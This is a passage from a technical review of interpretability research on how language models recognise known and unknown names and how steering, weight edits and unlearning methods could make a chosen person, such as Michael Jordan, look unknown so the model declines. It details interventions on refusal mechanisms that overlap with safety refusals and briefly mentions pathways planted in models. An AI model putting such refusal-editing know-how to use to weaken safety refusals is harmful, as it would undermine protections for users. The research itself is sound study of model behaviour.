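The Gemma experiments used SAEs trained on the base model, and the researchers identified the entity latents in that model too. The same latents still changed how often the chat model refused. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chat model, probably connected an existing recognition signal to a new behavior, declining to answer. Google's developers had included examples of refusals in that training to reduce hallucinations.

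Haiku's pickleball answer fits this account. The model had no information about Batkin in either format, but it apologised only in the assistant format. If suppression works by making the model treat Jordan as it treats Batkin, it may produce a refusal in a conversation and an invented sport in plain text. A model that was never trained to refuse when it lacks knowledge would have no refusal behaviour for the edit to trigger.

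How a model declines for lack of knowledge also overlaps with how it refuses harmful requests. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set contained a question about something fictional or unverifiable, a sensitive request about a real target, and a near-identical version of each that the model should answer. A typical template was a question about how to find a named target's phone number.

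For each of the two types of refusal, Son and colleagues took the internal states at the end of the prompt and subtracted those for answerable prompts from those for refused ones. In six models, the two directions were most similar at a layer between a quarter and halfway through the network, where their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. Later layers held more of what distinguished the two types. The researchers describe this as committing to a refusal first and specifying the grounds later.

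A probe trained to detect safety refusals also identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, not far above chance. This partial overlap is a reason for developers to be careful about intervening on the decision to refuse instead of on recognition. Doing so could change how the model treats harmful requests, or lead it to decline questions about Jordan on privacy grounds when the aim was for it not to know him. These are predictions, because the study did not suppress recognition of any known person.

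### Early commitment, late correction

Newer work on open models casts doubt on the idea that declining is the default in every model. If it were, removing recognition would be enough to bring back the refusal. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no definite answer and questions whose supporting text was missing or did not contain the answer. They did not specifically test unknown names.

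Their measure compares the two ways a reply could begin:

Δ = highest logit among tokens that start an answer − highest logit among tokens that start a refusal.

The second group has 17 declining tokens, including "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "I". A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, which made the best answering token about 26 times as likely as the best declining one. The sign of Δ matched whether the models then answered or declined in 97.6 percent of cases. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions.

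The researchers fitted an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP layer to find the components responsible. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first with pressure to keep every gate open and then with pressure to close them all. The components that mattered were those whose gates did not follow the pressure. Across models, a median of 5.2 percent of components mattered, ranging from 2.0 percent in Gemma 3 12B to 11.8 percent in Gemma 3 4B.

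The components that favored answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that favored declining. Even when a model correctly declined, support for answering built up over roughly the first 80 percent of its layers before falling sharply. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these models often answer wrongly because the correction comes late and is too weak.

They tested this by multiplying the output of each group. Strengthening the declining components by a factor of up to 3 cut wrongful answers by about a third but raised wrongful refusals from 32 to 41.5 percent. Even a factor of 1,000 left many wrongful answers. Strengthening the answering components by a factor of 10 almost eliminated wrongful refusals.

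The labels for the two groups are somewhat too simple, however. Removing the components that favored answering made the models switch from declining to answering far more often than from answering to declining (31.7 against 3.4 percent). It also made Δ much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. So those components evidently carry information about whether an answer exists, as well as making the models more likely to answer.

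This account is hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally decline by default, though the two may describe different models. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to start with a strong tendency to decline, which a familiar name suppresses. The ten open models seem to build towards an answer and correct it late, if at all. If so, the same edit at Jordan's name could make one model decline and another answer without the facts it would normally use.

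An edit made only at the name leaves the rest of the question unchanged. "Which sport does he play?" still calls for a sport, just as the sports features on the Batkin prompt pointed to one, and the components that favor answering can respond to that wording even if the name looks unfamiliar. For the model to decline, the change at the name has to reach the late components at the end of the prompt and outweigh the support for answering that has already built up. If the edit only weakens the transfer of facts about the person, the model will probably invent a sport. Unknown names may trigger a stronger correction than the unanswerable questions that Nguyen and colleagues used, since models have a specific signal for unknown names. Testing that would require steering known names at the name token alone and comparing the refusals with those from steering the end of the prompt.

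## Does the model rely on these signals, or does strong steering override it?

Most of the steering described so far moved the model's internal state far beyond anything an ordinary name produces. Steering that strong could make a model decline to answer even if the model never uses the recognition signal when it isn't being steered. If the model does rely on the signal, then setting the signal for Michael Jordan to its value for an unknown name should be enough to make the model decline. If it doesn't, only a large edit will work, and large edits are more likely to disturb other things in the model.

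Che and Li tested whether the model relies on these signals, using Gemma 2 2B's two entity latents and known–unknown directions in Gemma and Llama. They distinguish four claims about a signal: that it separates known names from unknown ones, that steering with it changes the model's answers, that its values on ordinary names are enough to produce the behaviour (sufficiency), and that the model's behaviour depends on those values (use). The original steering results support only the first two claims, but making a model forget a person with a small edit requires the third.

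They first repeated the earlier work and found that both latents still separated known names from unknown ones. On 400 questions about real names that Gemma did not know, steering with the unknown-entity latent raised the refusal rate from 33 to 79 percent, with similar rises for players, films, cities and songs.

Ferrando and colleagues reported a refusal rate of nearly 100 percent, and scoring explains part of the difference. They searched for typical refusal phrases, while Che and Li had a language model read each reply and count it as a refusal only if it contained no substantive answer. On the same replies, the phrase search gives a steered refusal rate of 92 percent, evidently because some replies used the language of refusal and then answered anyway.

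### Steering within the natural range

Next, Che and Li took 400 new questions about unknown names and set the unknown-entity latent to a chosen value at the name token only. Without any edit, the latent's reading had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. The "natural" target was 15.5, close to the 95th percentile of unedited readings. The high target was 117.8, the value that the published steering reaches. Each unit of steering adds about 0.2825 to the reading, so a strength of 400 adds 113 to the median of 4.8.

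| Unknown-entity latent at the name token | Questions declined, of 400 | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 148 (37.0%) | – |
| Set to 15.5 (natural) | 154 (38.5%) | +1.5 (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| Set to 117.8 (beyond the natural range) | 196 (49.0%) | +12.0 |

Moving the latent from a typical reading to a strong natural one produced only six extra refusals in 400, which is not a clear effect. Setting it to the high value did have a clear effect, but that value was nearly four times the largest reading on any unedited question. The model already treated these names as unknown, so the natural edit had less to change than it would with a famous name. Even so, if the latent drove refusals, the natural edit should have produced more of them.

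The original steering experiments edited both the name and the tokens after it, which raised refusals by 46 points. Bringing the latent to the same level, the high target, at the name token alone raised them by 12. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions from the same pool, but it suggests that most of the published effect came from the tokens after the name, just before the model begins its reply.

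Che and Li checked whether a natural-sized edit at a single token can change Gemma's behaviour at all. They used a different direction, built from pairs of prompts that told Gemma either to answer or to refuse. Setting the projection onto this direction to its average value on the "refuse" prompts raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts, so the method can detect an effect when there is one. However, they made this edit at the last token of the prompt, where it acts more directly on the reply, which gave it an advantage over the edit to the recognition latent.

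### Copying a value from an unknown name to a known one

The most relevant experiment for forgetting used matched pairs of questions. In each pair, one question was about a known name and the other asked the same kind of thing about an unknown name. Call the known-name question c₀ and the unknown-name question c₁, and let Z₀ and Z₁ be the values that the recognition signal naturally takes on them. Y(c, z) is 1 if the model declines question c when the signal has the value z, and 0 if it does not. Averaging over all pairs gives three quantities:

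natural contrast = average of Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)

installation = average of [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] ÷ natural contrast

removal = average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] ÷ natural contrast

The natural contrast is how much more often the model declines questions about unknown names than about known ones. Installation copies the unknown name's value into the question about the known name. This is the operation required for forgetting, where Jordan's name would get the value that the model computes for Michael Batkin. A result of 1 would mean that the model then declines questions about known names as often as questions about unknown ones. Removal does the reverse, making an unknown name look known.

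Che and Li tested 148 pairs on Gemma 2 2B and 400 on Llama 3.1 8B, always editing the name token. Gemma declined 30.4 percent of questions about known names and 58.1 percent of those about unknown names, a difference of 27.7 percentage points. Llama declined 30 percent and 74.75 percent, a difference of 44.75 points.

| Signal | Refusals on known names after installation | Change in points | Installation | Removal |
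|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity latent | 33.8% | +3.4 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemma, known-entity latent | 31.8% | +1.4 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, known–unknown direction | 37.8% | +7.4 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama, known–unknown direction | 70.0% | +40.0 | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Che and Li could not distinguish either latent's installation effect from zero. Copying the unknown-entity latent turned 13 answers into refusals, but it also turned 8 refusals into answers. These results weakly support the original idea of suppressing recognition of a person by editing one latent. Gemma's known–unknown direction did better, with an interval of 2.0 to 13.5 points, but most known names remained as answerable as before.

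Llama's result is very different, and is the best evidence so far that a modest edit can work on known names. Setting one projection at one token to a value that an ordinary unknown name produces raised the refusal rate from 30 to 70 percent. The names were real, and the model had shown some knowledge of them. But they were probably not all famous, since the model declined nearly a third of the questions about them before any edit. A global celebrity might be harder to suppress than the average name in this set, and the results don't separate out the best-known people.

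Installation had a strong effect in Llama and removal had almost none, whereas in Gemma removal had the larger effect. This may be because Llama declines if any one of several signals marks a name as unfamiliar. Adding one such signal to a known name would then be enough to make it decline, while removing one from an unknown name would leave the others in place. Gemma may be closer to needing several signals at once, so removing one would affect it more than adding one.

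A third test, downstream rescue, counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Che and Li first edited an earlier layer so that unknown names looked more familiar. They left that edit in place and restored the known–unknown signal to its original value at layer 15. Rescue is the share of the lost refusals that comes back:

rescue = refusals regained by restoring the signal ÷ refusals lost to the earlier edit

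In Llama, the earlier edit cut refusals from 299 to 249 of 400, and restoring the signal brought back 13 of the lost 50. In Gemma, restoring it brought back only 2 of 22. One unfamiliar-looking signal is therefore not always enough for a refusal, or nearly all of the lost refusals would have returned. Most of the earlier edit's effect did not depend on this signal, so neither direction can be the only path from recognition to refusal.

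These weak results for removal and rescue matter much more to a researcher who wants to explain why Llama declines than to a developer who wants it to stop talking about Jordan, because the developer's task requires only installation.

### A familiar name without its familiar signal

In another experiment, Che and Li measured correct answers instead of refusals. They used 500 pairs of common and rare names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name. The common name also raised the known-entity latent's activation, so the latent might have given the model access to the facts.

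To test this, the researchers copied internal values from the common-name question into the rare-name question. Copying the whole residual-stream vector at the name token raised accuracy by 10.6 points, almost the full advantage of the common-name question. Copying only the known-entity latent changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval of −2.0 to 1.6. The information that helps the model answer is therefore present at the name token, but not in this latent.

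The experiment strengthened a recognition signal rather than weakening one, so it does not prove that a model could still recall facts about a person after suppression. But if raising the latent does not improve recall, lowering it is unlikely to prevent recall. Copying the whole vector from an unknown name would have a much larger effect, but it would also change which person the model answers about. In Agarwal's swaps between pairs such as France and Japan, models answered about the other item, so a model asked about Jordan but given Batkin's whole vector would probably answer about Batkin.

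Single latents were also ineffective in a much larger model. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search for entity latents on Qwen3.6-27B, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning. The best latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with it did not make the model's refusals match its knowledge any better. Ablating 200 latents together made the model give more wrong answers to questions about known names.

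### Perfect detection of invented names

Galeone and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting invented names and controlling how Gemma 2 2B responds to them. Their probe made no errors from layer 5 onwards, and one SAE latent in layer 22 fired on 88 percent of the invented names and none of the real ones. Amplifying that latent by up to 50 times did not change the refusal rate, and the only visible effect was that the model lost two correct answers about real things. Ablating the 500 neurons that best separated the two groups also changed nothing.

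They explain this by the angle between two directions. The detection direction separates invented names from real ones, and the refusal direction pushes the model towards a refusal. The angle between them is about 83 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.12, so a push of length 10 along the detection direction moves the model only 1.2 along the refusal direction. Another detection direction, which they built from average internal states, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, and steering with it made refusals rarer.

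The 83-degree figure deserves some caution because it is the angle between two directions that Galeone and colleagues built from short word lists. For each direction, they averaged the model's output weights for one list and subtracted the average for another. Their detection direction favors openings such as "Unfortunately" and "There" over "The" and "Paris". Their refusal direction favors "No" and "cannot" over "Yes" and "The". The two pairs of lists also share some words. Both directions favor "I" and disfavor "The", but "It" counts towards detection and against refusal. Different lists could give a different angle, although the researchers report that several variants led to the same overall conclusion.

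A direction made from words like "Unfortunately" is already partly a refusal direction, and steering with it cut the share of made-up answers from about 70 to about 40 percent on 100 questions about invented things. The "failed control" in the paper's title therefore describes the latent, the neurons and the averaged direction better than it describes this direction.

Other models had similar geometry, with a cosine between detection and refusal of 0.12 to 0.20, but behaved very differently. Asked about invented things, Gemma 2 2B made up answers to most questions, Llama 3.2 1B refused every question, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused about 40 percent. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle cannot be used to predict whether a model will refuse or how easy it is to steer. A developer would have to measure both in the model concerned. The samples were small, mostly 20 to 55 questions per condition,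 and the steering tests on Llama and Qwen used only 15 questions about invented things and 15 about real ones.

*Detection Without Correction (2026)* reports a similar failure for probes that detect hallucinations. Steering along the probes' directions corrected 0 percent of cases across several architectures and model sizes. The paper suggests that such directions accompany the process by which a model commits to an answer but do not cause it.

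Galeone and colleagues' most successful edit would be poorly suited to making a model treat a known person as unknown. They rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal and tested it on 60 new questions about invented things. Refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented names, and from 13 to 60 percent for invented facts with plausible dates or institutions. But only one of 55 questions about real things turned into a refusal, and the model still answered all 25 easy ones correctly. The edit is well suited to reducing hallucinations because it makes the model more likely to refuse doubtful questions and leaves well-known facts alone, but suppressing Jordan requires changing how the model responds to well-known facts.

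### Is one edited token enough?

Some of these weak results may come from editing too little of the model. If recognition depends on many tokens and layers, changing one value at the name token will miss most of it.

Che and Li's data support this objection. Setting their refusal direction to zero at one token in one layer lowered refusals by 5 points, while ablating it at every token and layer lowered them by 45. They also ran the tests on 147 SAE latents, across six layers, that help the very small model Pythia 70M choose between "is" and "are". Installing the values of the whole set accounted for about 95 percent of the natural difference, and so did removing them. This result about grammar in a very small model is only weak evidence about famous people, but it suggests that a set of recognition latents across several layers might work much better than the best single one. Nobody has yet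 run that test on known names.

Each extra token position in the edit makes it harder to limit the effect to one person. Unlike Jordan's name token, the tokens that end a prompt appear in every conversation, including those that don't mention Jordan.

Che and Li's result also depended on how they wrote the values into the model. With the 147 grammar latents, they compared a simple edit along the latents' directions with a more exact method, which searched for a change that reproduced the requested activations almost perfectly. The exact method gave weaker installation (0.80 against 0.95) and weaker rescue (0.56 against 0.88). Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE's activations, so reproducing the requested activations does not guarantee the intended effect.

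### Do later layers compensate?

Later parts of a model can also offset an edit. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied factual recall and found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads in several models, and described the repair as imperfect and noisy. Che and Li acknowledge that such compensation could make Llama's recognition direction look less important than it is.

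Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a more exact account. They had four models judge simple factual statements as true or false, and changed the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict. Other components, which they call counterweights, were already pushing against those neurons before any edit. Nothing has to switch on for the model to repair itself, because weakening the main signal also weakens the opposition to it. Within the natural range, they describe the contribution of each such component with a straight line:

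contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal, with 1 for the unedited model, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. The number γ is fixed for each component and is negative for a counterweight. Suppose the main signal adds 5 units to the verdict, and a counterweight has own = 1 and γ = −2. The counterweight contributes 1 − 2 = −1 in the unedited model and +1 without the main signal. Removing the main signal therefore takes 5 units from the verdict, but the change in the counterweight adds 2, so the verdict weakens by only 3. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights.

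These experiments tested judgments about statements rather than name recognition, but they show how an ablation can understate what a component does. This helps defend the claim that the recognition signal is part of the model's mechanism. It does little to help a developer, though, because if later layers offset part of the edit in an experiment, they will also do so in the finished product, and users will still get answers about Jordan.

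### Can an unnatural edit still be useful?

A large edit may work through a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for? (2023)* shows how this can happen. Suppose an internal state has two parts, with the value (1, 0) for a known name and (−1, 0) for an unknown one. Later layers read only the second part, which is always 0 in practice.

Suppose a researcher copies the unknown name's value along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The known name's state changes from (1, 0) to (0, −1). Because the second part is no longer 0, later layers respond to it and the model may decline to answer. The direction separates the names and the edit changes the behaviour, even though the model never used either part this way before the edit. Che and Li point out that edits to the residual stream, like theirs, are less prone to this illusion than edits inside an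 MLP.

It is hard to tell from the edited state alone whether this has happened. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models and then ran about 1.4 million edits on grammar and pronoun tasks. They note that even harmless edits can produce states far from any natural one, which makes such distance an imperfect warning sign. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural state was worse than chance at identifying which successful edits relied on a planted pathway.

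In models without planted pathways, the problem was much rarer. Among successful edits in GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 percent depended on later neurons leaving their natural range. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, where about 30 percent of one method's successes on the grammar task depended on such activity. Liu and Chen had deliberately kept that method away from the model's main signal. Hidden pathways may therefore explain why an edit makes a model decline, but they should not be the default explanation.

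In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common kinds of intervention often push models into unnatural states. They argue that the harm depends on what a researcher wants to claim. If adding a latent at a strength of 400 puts Gemma in an unnatural state, the experiment can still show that this addition makes Gemma decline, but it is weaker evidence that the latent is why Gemma normally declines.

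Brzezinka provides the clearest case of control over known names, using the direction for familiar athletes described earlier to steer Gemma-4-12B. Without steering, the model declined to identify 24 percent of 42 well-known athletes. Refusals rose steadily with stronger steering towards "unfamiliar", reaching 100 percent at the strongest setting and 98 percent when that setting was repeated with random sampling. Random directions of the same size made the text incoherent and never produced a refusal, so the effect did not come simply from disturbing the model.

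This edit was weaker at each token than the original Gemma 2 steering. At its strongest, the added vector was about 39 percent as long as a typical residual-stream vector, while Ferrando and colleagues added one about twice as long as the residual-stream vector. But Brzezinka added it at every position, including each new word of the reply, and estimated the direction from the same 42 athletes. The experiment shows that steering can force refusals about known people, but Brzezinka says it does not show that the model itself uses familiarity to decide whether to refuse. Of the four model families tested, only Gemma ever refused. The others gave no refusals in 1,600 answers each, and Brzezinka did not test whether steering could make them refuse.

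*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective (2026)* proves that steering almost always moves a model into an internal state that no prompt could produce. A developer therefore can't learn how the steered model will behave by prompting the unsteered one. They would have to test the steered model on questions about the person, questions about other people, and unrelated tasks.

If the goal is only to make the model decline, the evidence favors known–unknown directions over single latents, even though the latents are easier to interpret. A sensible first attempt would be to set the projection at the name token to a value from an ordinary unknown name, which worked in Llama. If that fails, as it mostly did in Gemma 2 2B, the developer can increase the strength or edit more positions, at a greater risk of side effects. Detection scores poorly predict which signal will work, so the choice should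 depend on refusal rates for names that the model normally answers about correctly.

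## How can one chosen person be made to look unknown?

The known-entity latent fires on many names, so an edit aimed at Michael Jordan needs a way to single him out. An editor can search the text for his name, test the model's internal state, or train on examples that contrast him with people the model should still recognise.

### Editing at the person's name

The simplest way to decide when to edit the model's activations is a text search. A program finds each occurrence of "Michael Jordan" in the conversation and edits the residual stream at the name token in one layer. Each edit takes one vector operation, and conversations without the name are unchanged.

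The crudest edit is to steer with the unknown-entity direction d at the name token. Ferrando and colleagues also steered the tokens that close the user's turn, which causes a problem when the edit should affect only one person. If a user mentions Jordan in a question about his teammate Scottie Pippen, a program that finds Jordan's name and steers the closing tokens may make the model decline to talk about Pippen. Steering only the name token avoids this, but most of the effect on refusals seems to come from the closing tokens.

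A more careful edit sets the signal to a value that an unknown name produces. For an SAE latent with a reading of a and a target of a*, the edit is

x′ = x + (a* − a)d / g,

where g is how much the reading rises when one unit of d is added. It isn't 1, because an SAE uses one vector to read a latent and another to write it. Moving the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B from its typical reading to Che and Li's natural target takes about 38 units of d, less than a tenth of the weakest steering in the original refusal experiments.

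The developer can set the vector's projection onto a known–unknown direction to the average value for unknown names. In the earlier two-dimensional example, this would move Jordan's vector from (3, 4) to (−1, 4), which is the average vector for unknown names.

Che and Li mostly took the target value from a matching question about an unknown name, which a finished product would not have. As a check, they also used group averages. With an average, the edit needs only a stored direction, one stored number and a rule for when to apply them. This type of edit often worked on known names in Llama 3.1 8B but seldom in Gemma 2 2B.

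Those results are averages over many names. No published study seems to have used a run-time gate to change the known-entity latent for one famous person and then measured how the model treated everyone else. The text search in such a system would also miss "MJ" unless somebody listed it.

### Removing a direction from the weights

A developer can avoid run-time code by changing the weights instead. If d is a row vector of length 1, the edit to a weight matrix W is

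W′ = W − W dᵀd.

The edit subtracts from each row of W the part that points along d. For example, if d = (1, 0), the row (2, 5) becomes (0, 5). The developer has to edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the attention and MLP output matrices in each layer, because any matrix left out could write the direction back in. The edited model runs as fast as the original.

When Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction from Gemma, the model refused less often, which is the opposite of the effect needed to make a person look unknown. Removing the known-entity direction would be closer to the aim, but the model would lose the same signal for every other name. Permanent removal therefore makes sense only if the direction is specific to one person.

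### A direction for one person

The obvious way to find a person signature for Jordan is to average the model's internal states over prompts about him and subtract the average over similar prompts about other players. This removes what basketball players have in common, so what remains should be specific to him.

Mahmood and colleagues built their method, ERUF, around such signatures. They chose 11 real musicians, including Beyoncé, Taylor Swift and the band Queen, and turned 604 facts about them into 5,824 prompts. The prompts include direct questions about a fact, questions that set it in a wider context, requests to confirm it, questions that require reasoning about it, and false statements. The researchers recorded activations inside the MLP layers and averaged them over all the tokens in a prompt, so a signature covers the whole prompt, not only the name token.

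Their contrast set is a weakness. As they describe the method under its earlier name, KIF, they did not compare the musician with other people. They compared the musician with random noise:

d = average over prompts about the person − average over random vectors.

For example, suppose prompts about Beyoncé average (5, 1), prompts about Taylor Swift average (5, −1), and noise averages (0, 0). The first coordinate might stand for "popular singer" and the second for what distinguishes the two. Contrasting Beyoncé with noise gives a direction close to (0.98, 0.20), on which she scores 5.1 and Swift 4.7, so an edit along it would affect both singers almost equally. Contrasting her with Swift gives (0, 1), on which they score 1 and −1. The researchers acknowledge that noise may not always separate a person from genuine off-topic prompts.

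With a signature in hand, the method shrinks only the part of the internal state h that lies along it, (d·h)d:

h′ = h + α · σ(k(z − τ)) · (d·h)d.

Here α starts at −1, which would completely remove the part along the signature. The function σ is a gate with values between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). Its input z is how many standard deviations the projection d·h lies above its usual value. The threshold τ is the z at which the gate is half open, and k controls how abruptly it opens. Mahmood and colleagues used τ = 3 and k = 1.6. The table compares that setting with a steeper, hypothetical one.

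| z | Gate with k = 5, τ = 2 (invented) | Gate with k = 1.6, τ = 3 (ERUF) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 83.2% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 96.1% |

Suppose the projection averages 2 on ordinary prompts, with a standard deviation of 2. A prompt about the target has a projection of 8, so z = 3, and a prompt about someone similar has a projection of 4, so z = 1. The steep gate reduces the target's projection from 8 to 0.05 and the other person's only from 4 to 3.97. ERUF's gate reduces them to 4 and 3.84, so ERUF needs a signature on which the target is four or five standard deviations above the average.

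A fully open gate also overshoots in this example, taking the projection to 0 when the ordinary value is 2. A developer could aim for the ordinary value instead by replacing α(d·h) with (2 − d·h) in the formula. The target would then look like an average person along this direction rather than someone with an unusually low score.

ERUF weakens the direction for Beyoncé, not the signal that her name is known, so even a perfect signature would not make it equivalent to suppressing recognition. If the "known" signal survives, the model could make up an answer, as Claude did about the papers of Andrej Karpathy, whose name was familiar to it. But weakening a person's own direction early enough might also weaken recognition, since in Claude, features specific to Jordan feed the "known answer" features.

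### Training the suppression into an adapter

Mahmood and colleagues use the gated edit only as a temporary step. While it runs, they record each prompt that opens the gate, along with the refusal the edited model should give and the original model's factual answer. They then train a LoRA adapter on these records. The adapter leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, at ERUF's rank of 4, the adapter has 32,768 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. A single adapter covers all the people to be forgotten.

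The training objective adds up five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Favouring the factual answer over the refusal | 1 |
| Factual unlikelihood | Giving probability to the words of the factual answer | 0.03 |
| Name-token unlikelihood | Giving probability to the person's name within a refusal | 0.02 |
| Divergence | Changing the model's predictions on harmless prompts | 0.03 |
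| Weight consolidation | Changing weights that matter for about 800 harmless prompts | 5.0 |

The weights can't be compared directly because the terms have different scales. The penalty on the name tokens at each step of the reply is −log(1 − p), where p is their combined probability. It is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 0.01 if p is 0.01. The penalty is there because a polite refusal often repeats the person's name.

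None of the five terms in the objective contains the signature. The first three act on the words of the answer, and the last two keep the rest of the model stable. The signature determines which examples enter the training data, but the objective doesn't require the finished adapter to shrink the state along it. The adapter also sits in the attention layers, while the original edit acted on the MLPs. The result is therefore closer to ordinary refusal training than the description of the run-time edit suggests.

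The researchers repeated the training on Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out one term each time. They measured how often the model named the target, and how the probability of target words in the first ten steps of the answer compared with that in the original model.

| Training | Prompts on which the model named the target | Early probability of target words, relative to original |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0% | 0.066 |
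| Without name-token unlikelihood | 3.33% | 0.275 |
| Without factual unlikelihood | 0% | 0.098 |

Mahmood and colleagues classify the second row as unstable and the third as concealment, but by their own thresholds (a naming rate of up to 5 percent and a relative probability below 1), all three rows count as true erasure. The name-token term seems to help, but 3.33 percent could be as little as one prompt in 30, and each result comes from a single run. The signature stayed in place throughout, so these ablations don't show how much it contributes.

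### Training the recognition latents themselves

Other methods specify only what the model should answer. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* edits the weights so that the model answers any question about Jackie Chan with "Unknown" or something similar, while its answers to other questions stay the same. Yamashita and colleagues instead specify what the recognition signal should be, so their study is the closest published test of the idea behind this approach.

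They count SAE latents with a separation score above 0.4 as known latents, and those below −0.4 as unknown latents. They then feed the model the target's name by itself, with no sentence around it, and read each latent's value u at the last token, before the SAE's threshold sets small values to zero. For one layer, the loss is

loss = Σ over known latents of max(u + c, 0) + Σ over unknown latents of max(−u + c, 0),

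with c = 1. A known latent with a reading of 3 adds 4 to the loss and stops contributing when its reading falls to −1. An unknown latent with a reading of −2 adds 3 and stops contributing at 1. Once every latent has passed its mark, the loss is zero and there is nothing left to push. Training on all layers at once was unstable, so the researchers picked a random layer each time, for up to 200 rounds of five steps.

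This target is strict because the loss reaches zero only when every unknown latent is positive at once. A latent can qualify as unknown even if it fires on fewer than half of the invented names, so an ordinary unknown name may never activate them all together. A model trained to zero loss could therefore treat Stephen King as more unknown than anyone it actually doesn't know.

The test covered 100 people from RWKU, a benchmark of questions about real, famous people. The "related questions" in the table cover knowledge close to the target that the model should keep. TriviaQA is a general knowledge test.

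| Score | Llama 3.1 8B before | After | Gemma 2 9B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the target | 81.1 | 46.8 | 80.1 | 57.1 |
| Related questions | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 82.2 |
| TriviaQA | 68.9 | 65.8 | 67.5 | 64.2 |

The method reduces what the models say correctly about real, well-known people, and it is fairly selective, but the models still answer about half of the questions correctly. To protect other knowledge, the researchers stopped at the last saved version before the score on related questions had fallen by more than 10 percent. They had to stop there because the loss has no term for other people.

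One comparison method serves as a control because it also trains on the last token of the person's name but pushes the internal state in a random direction. In Llama, this lowered the score on the target from 81.1 to 56.9, about 70 percent of the drop that the recognition latents achieved. In Gemma, it lowered the score by only 5 points, compared with 23 for the recognition latents. Much of the effect in Llama may therefore come from disturbing the name token in any way, while the Gemma result supports the choice of recognition latents in particular.

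Yamashita and colleagues also checked whether the names looked unknown inside the model. For 20 people, the known latents fired less often after training and the unknown latents fired more often, mainly in the middle and later layers. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to give text about the person a lower probability, partly suppressed the known latents but did not activate the unknown ones. However, the models they checked had been trained until they failed every question about the target or reached the training limit. The more usable models in the table had less training and may still partly recognise the names.

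### Moving a person towards "I can't answer"

A third group of methods trains a model's internal states towards those that come before a refusal. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, computed the difference between two averages of an MLP layer's output a:

r = average of a over questions the model declines − average of a over questions to forget.

*LUNAR* then trains that layer to output a + r on the questions to forget, and its original a on the questions to keep. The loss is the average distance between the layer's output and these targets. The shift applies at every token of the question, not only at the name. *LUNAR* trains only the last matrix in the MLP, which takes little compute. *TULIP* (2026), a later unlearning method, uses the target a + c·r, where c sets how far the states should move.

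To choose the layer, Shen and colleagues compared each layer's replies with two sets of sentences. They wanted replies close in meaning to an apology for not having the information, and far from talk of danger or ethics.

*LUNAR* makes the forgotten person resemble a reference set of questions that the model declines, so the result depends on which questions are chosen. The paper tries harmful requests, which trigger safety refusals, and 200 questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws, which the model says it cannot answer. Using the imaginary questions comes close to making the person look unknown, while using harmful requests makes the person look forbidden, which may also produce a refusal but for a different internal reason.

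Most of the tests used invented companies and authors that the researchers had first taught to the models. The researchers also removed single well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, from three models with about 7 billion parameters. Afterwards, the models' answers had no words in common with the correct ones, whichever reference set the researchers used. For facts the models were supposed to keep, the word overlap with the correct answers was about 0.98 in Llama 2 and Qwen 2 and 0.86 in Gemma. Removing one fact is much easier than removing everything about Shakespeare, so these results don't show that the method would work on a famous person.

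Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, trained known–unknown steering into a model for a different purpose. They asked each question ten times and called it known if at least seven answers were right, and unknown if at least seven were wrong. They then computed a known–unknown direction at the last token of the question and trained part of one layer towards these targets:

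known questions: a + α(known average − unknown average)

unknown questions: a + α(unknown average − known average)

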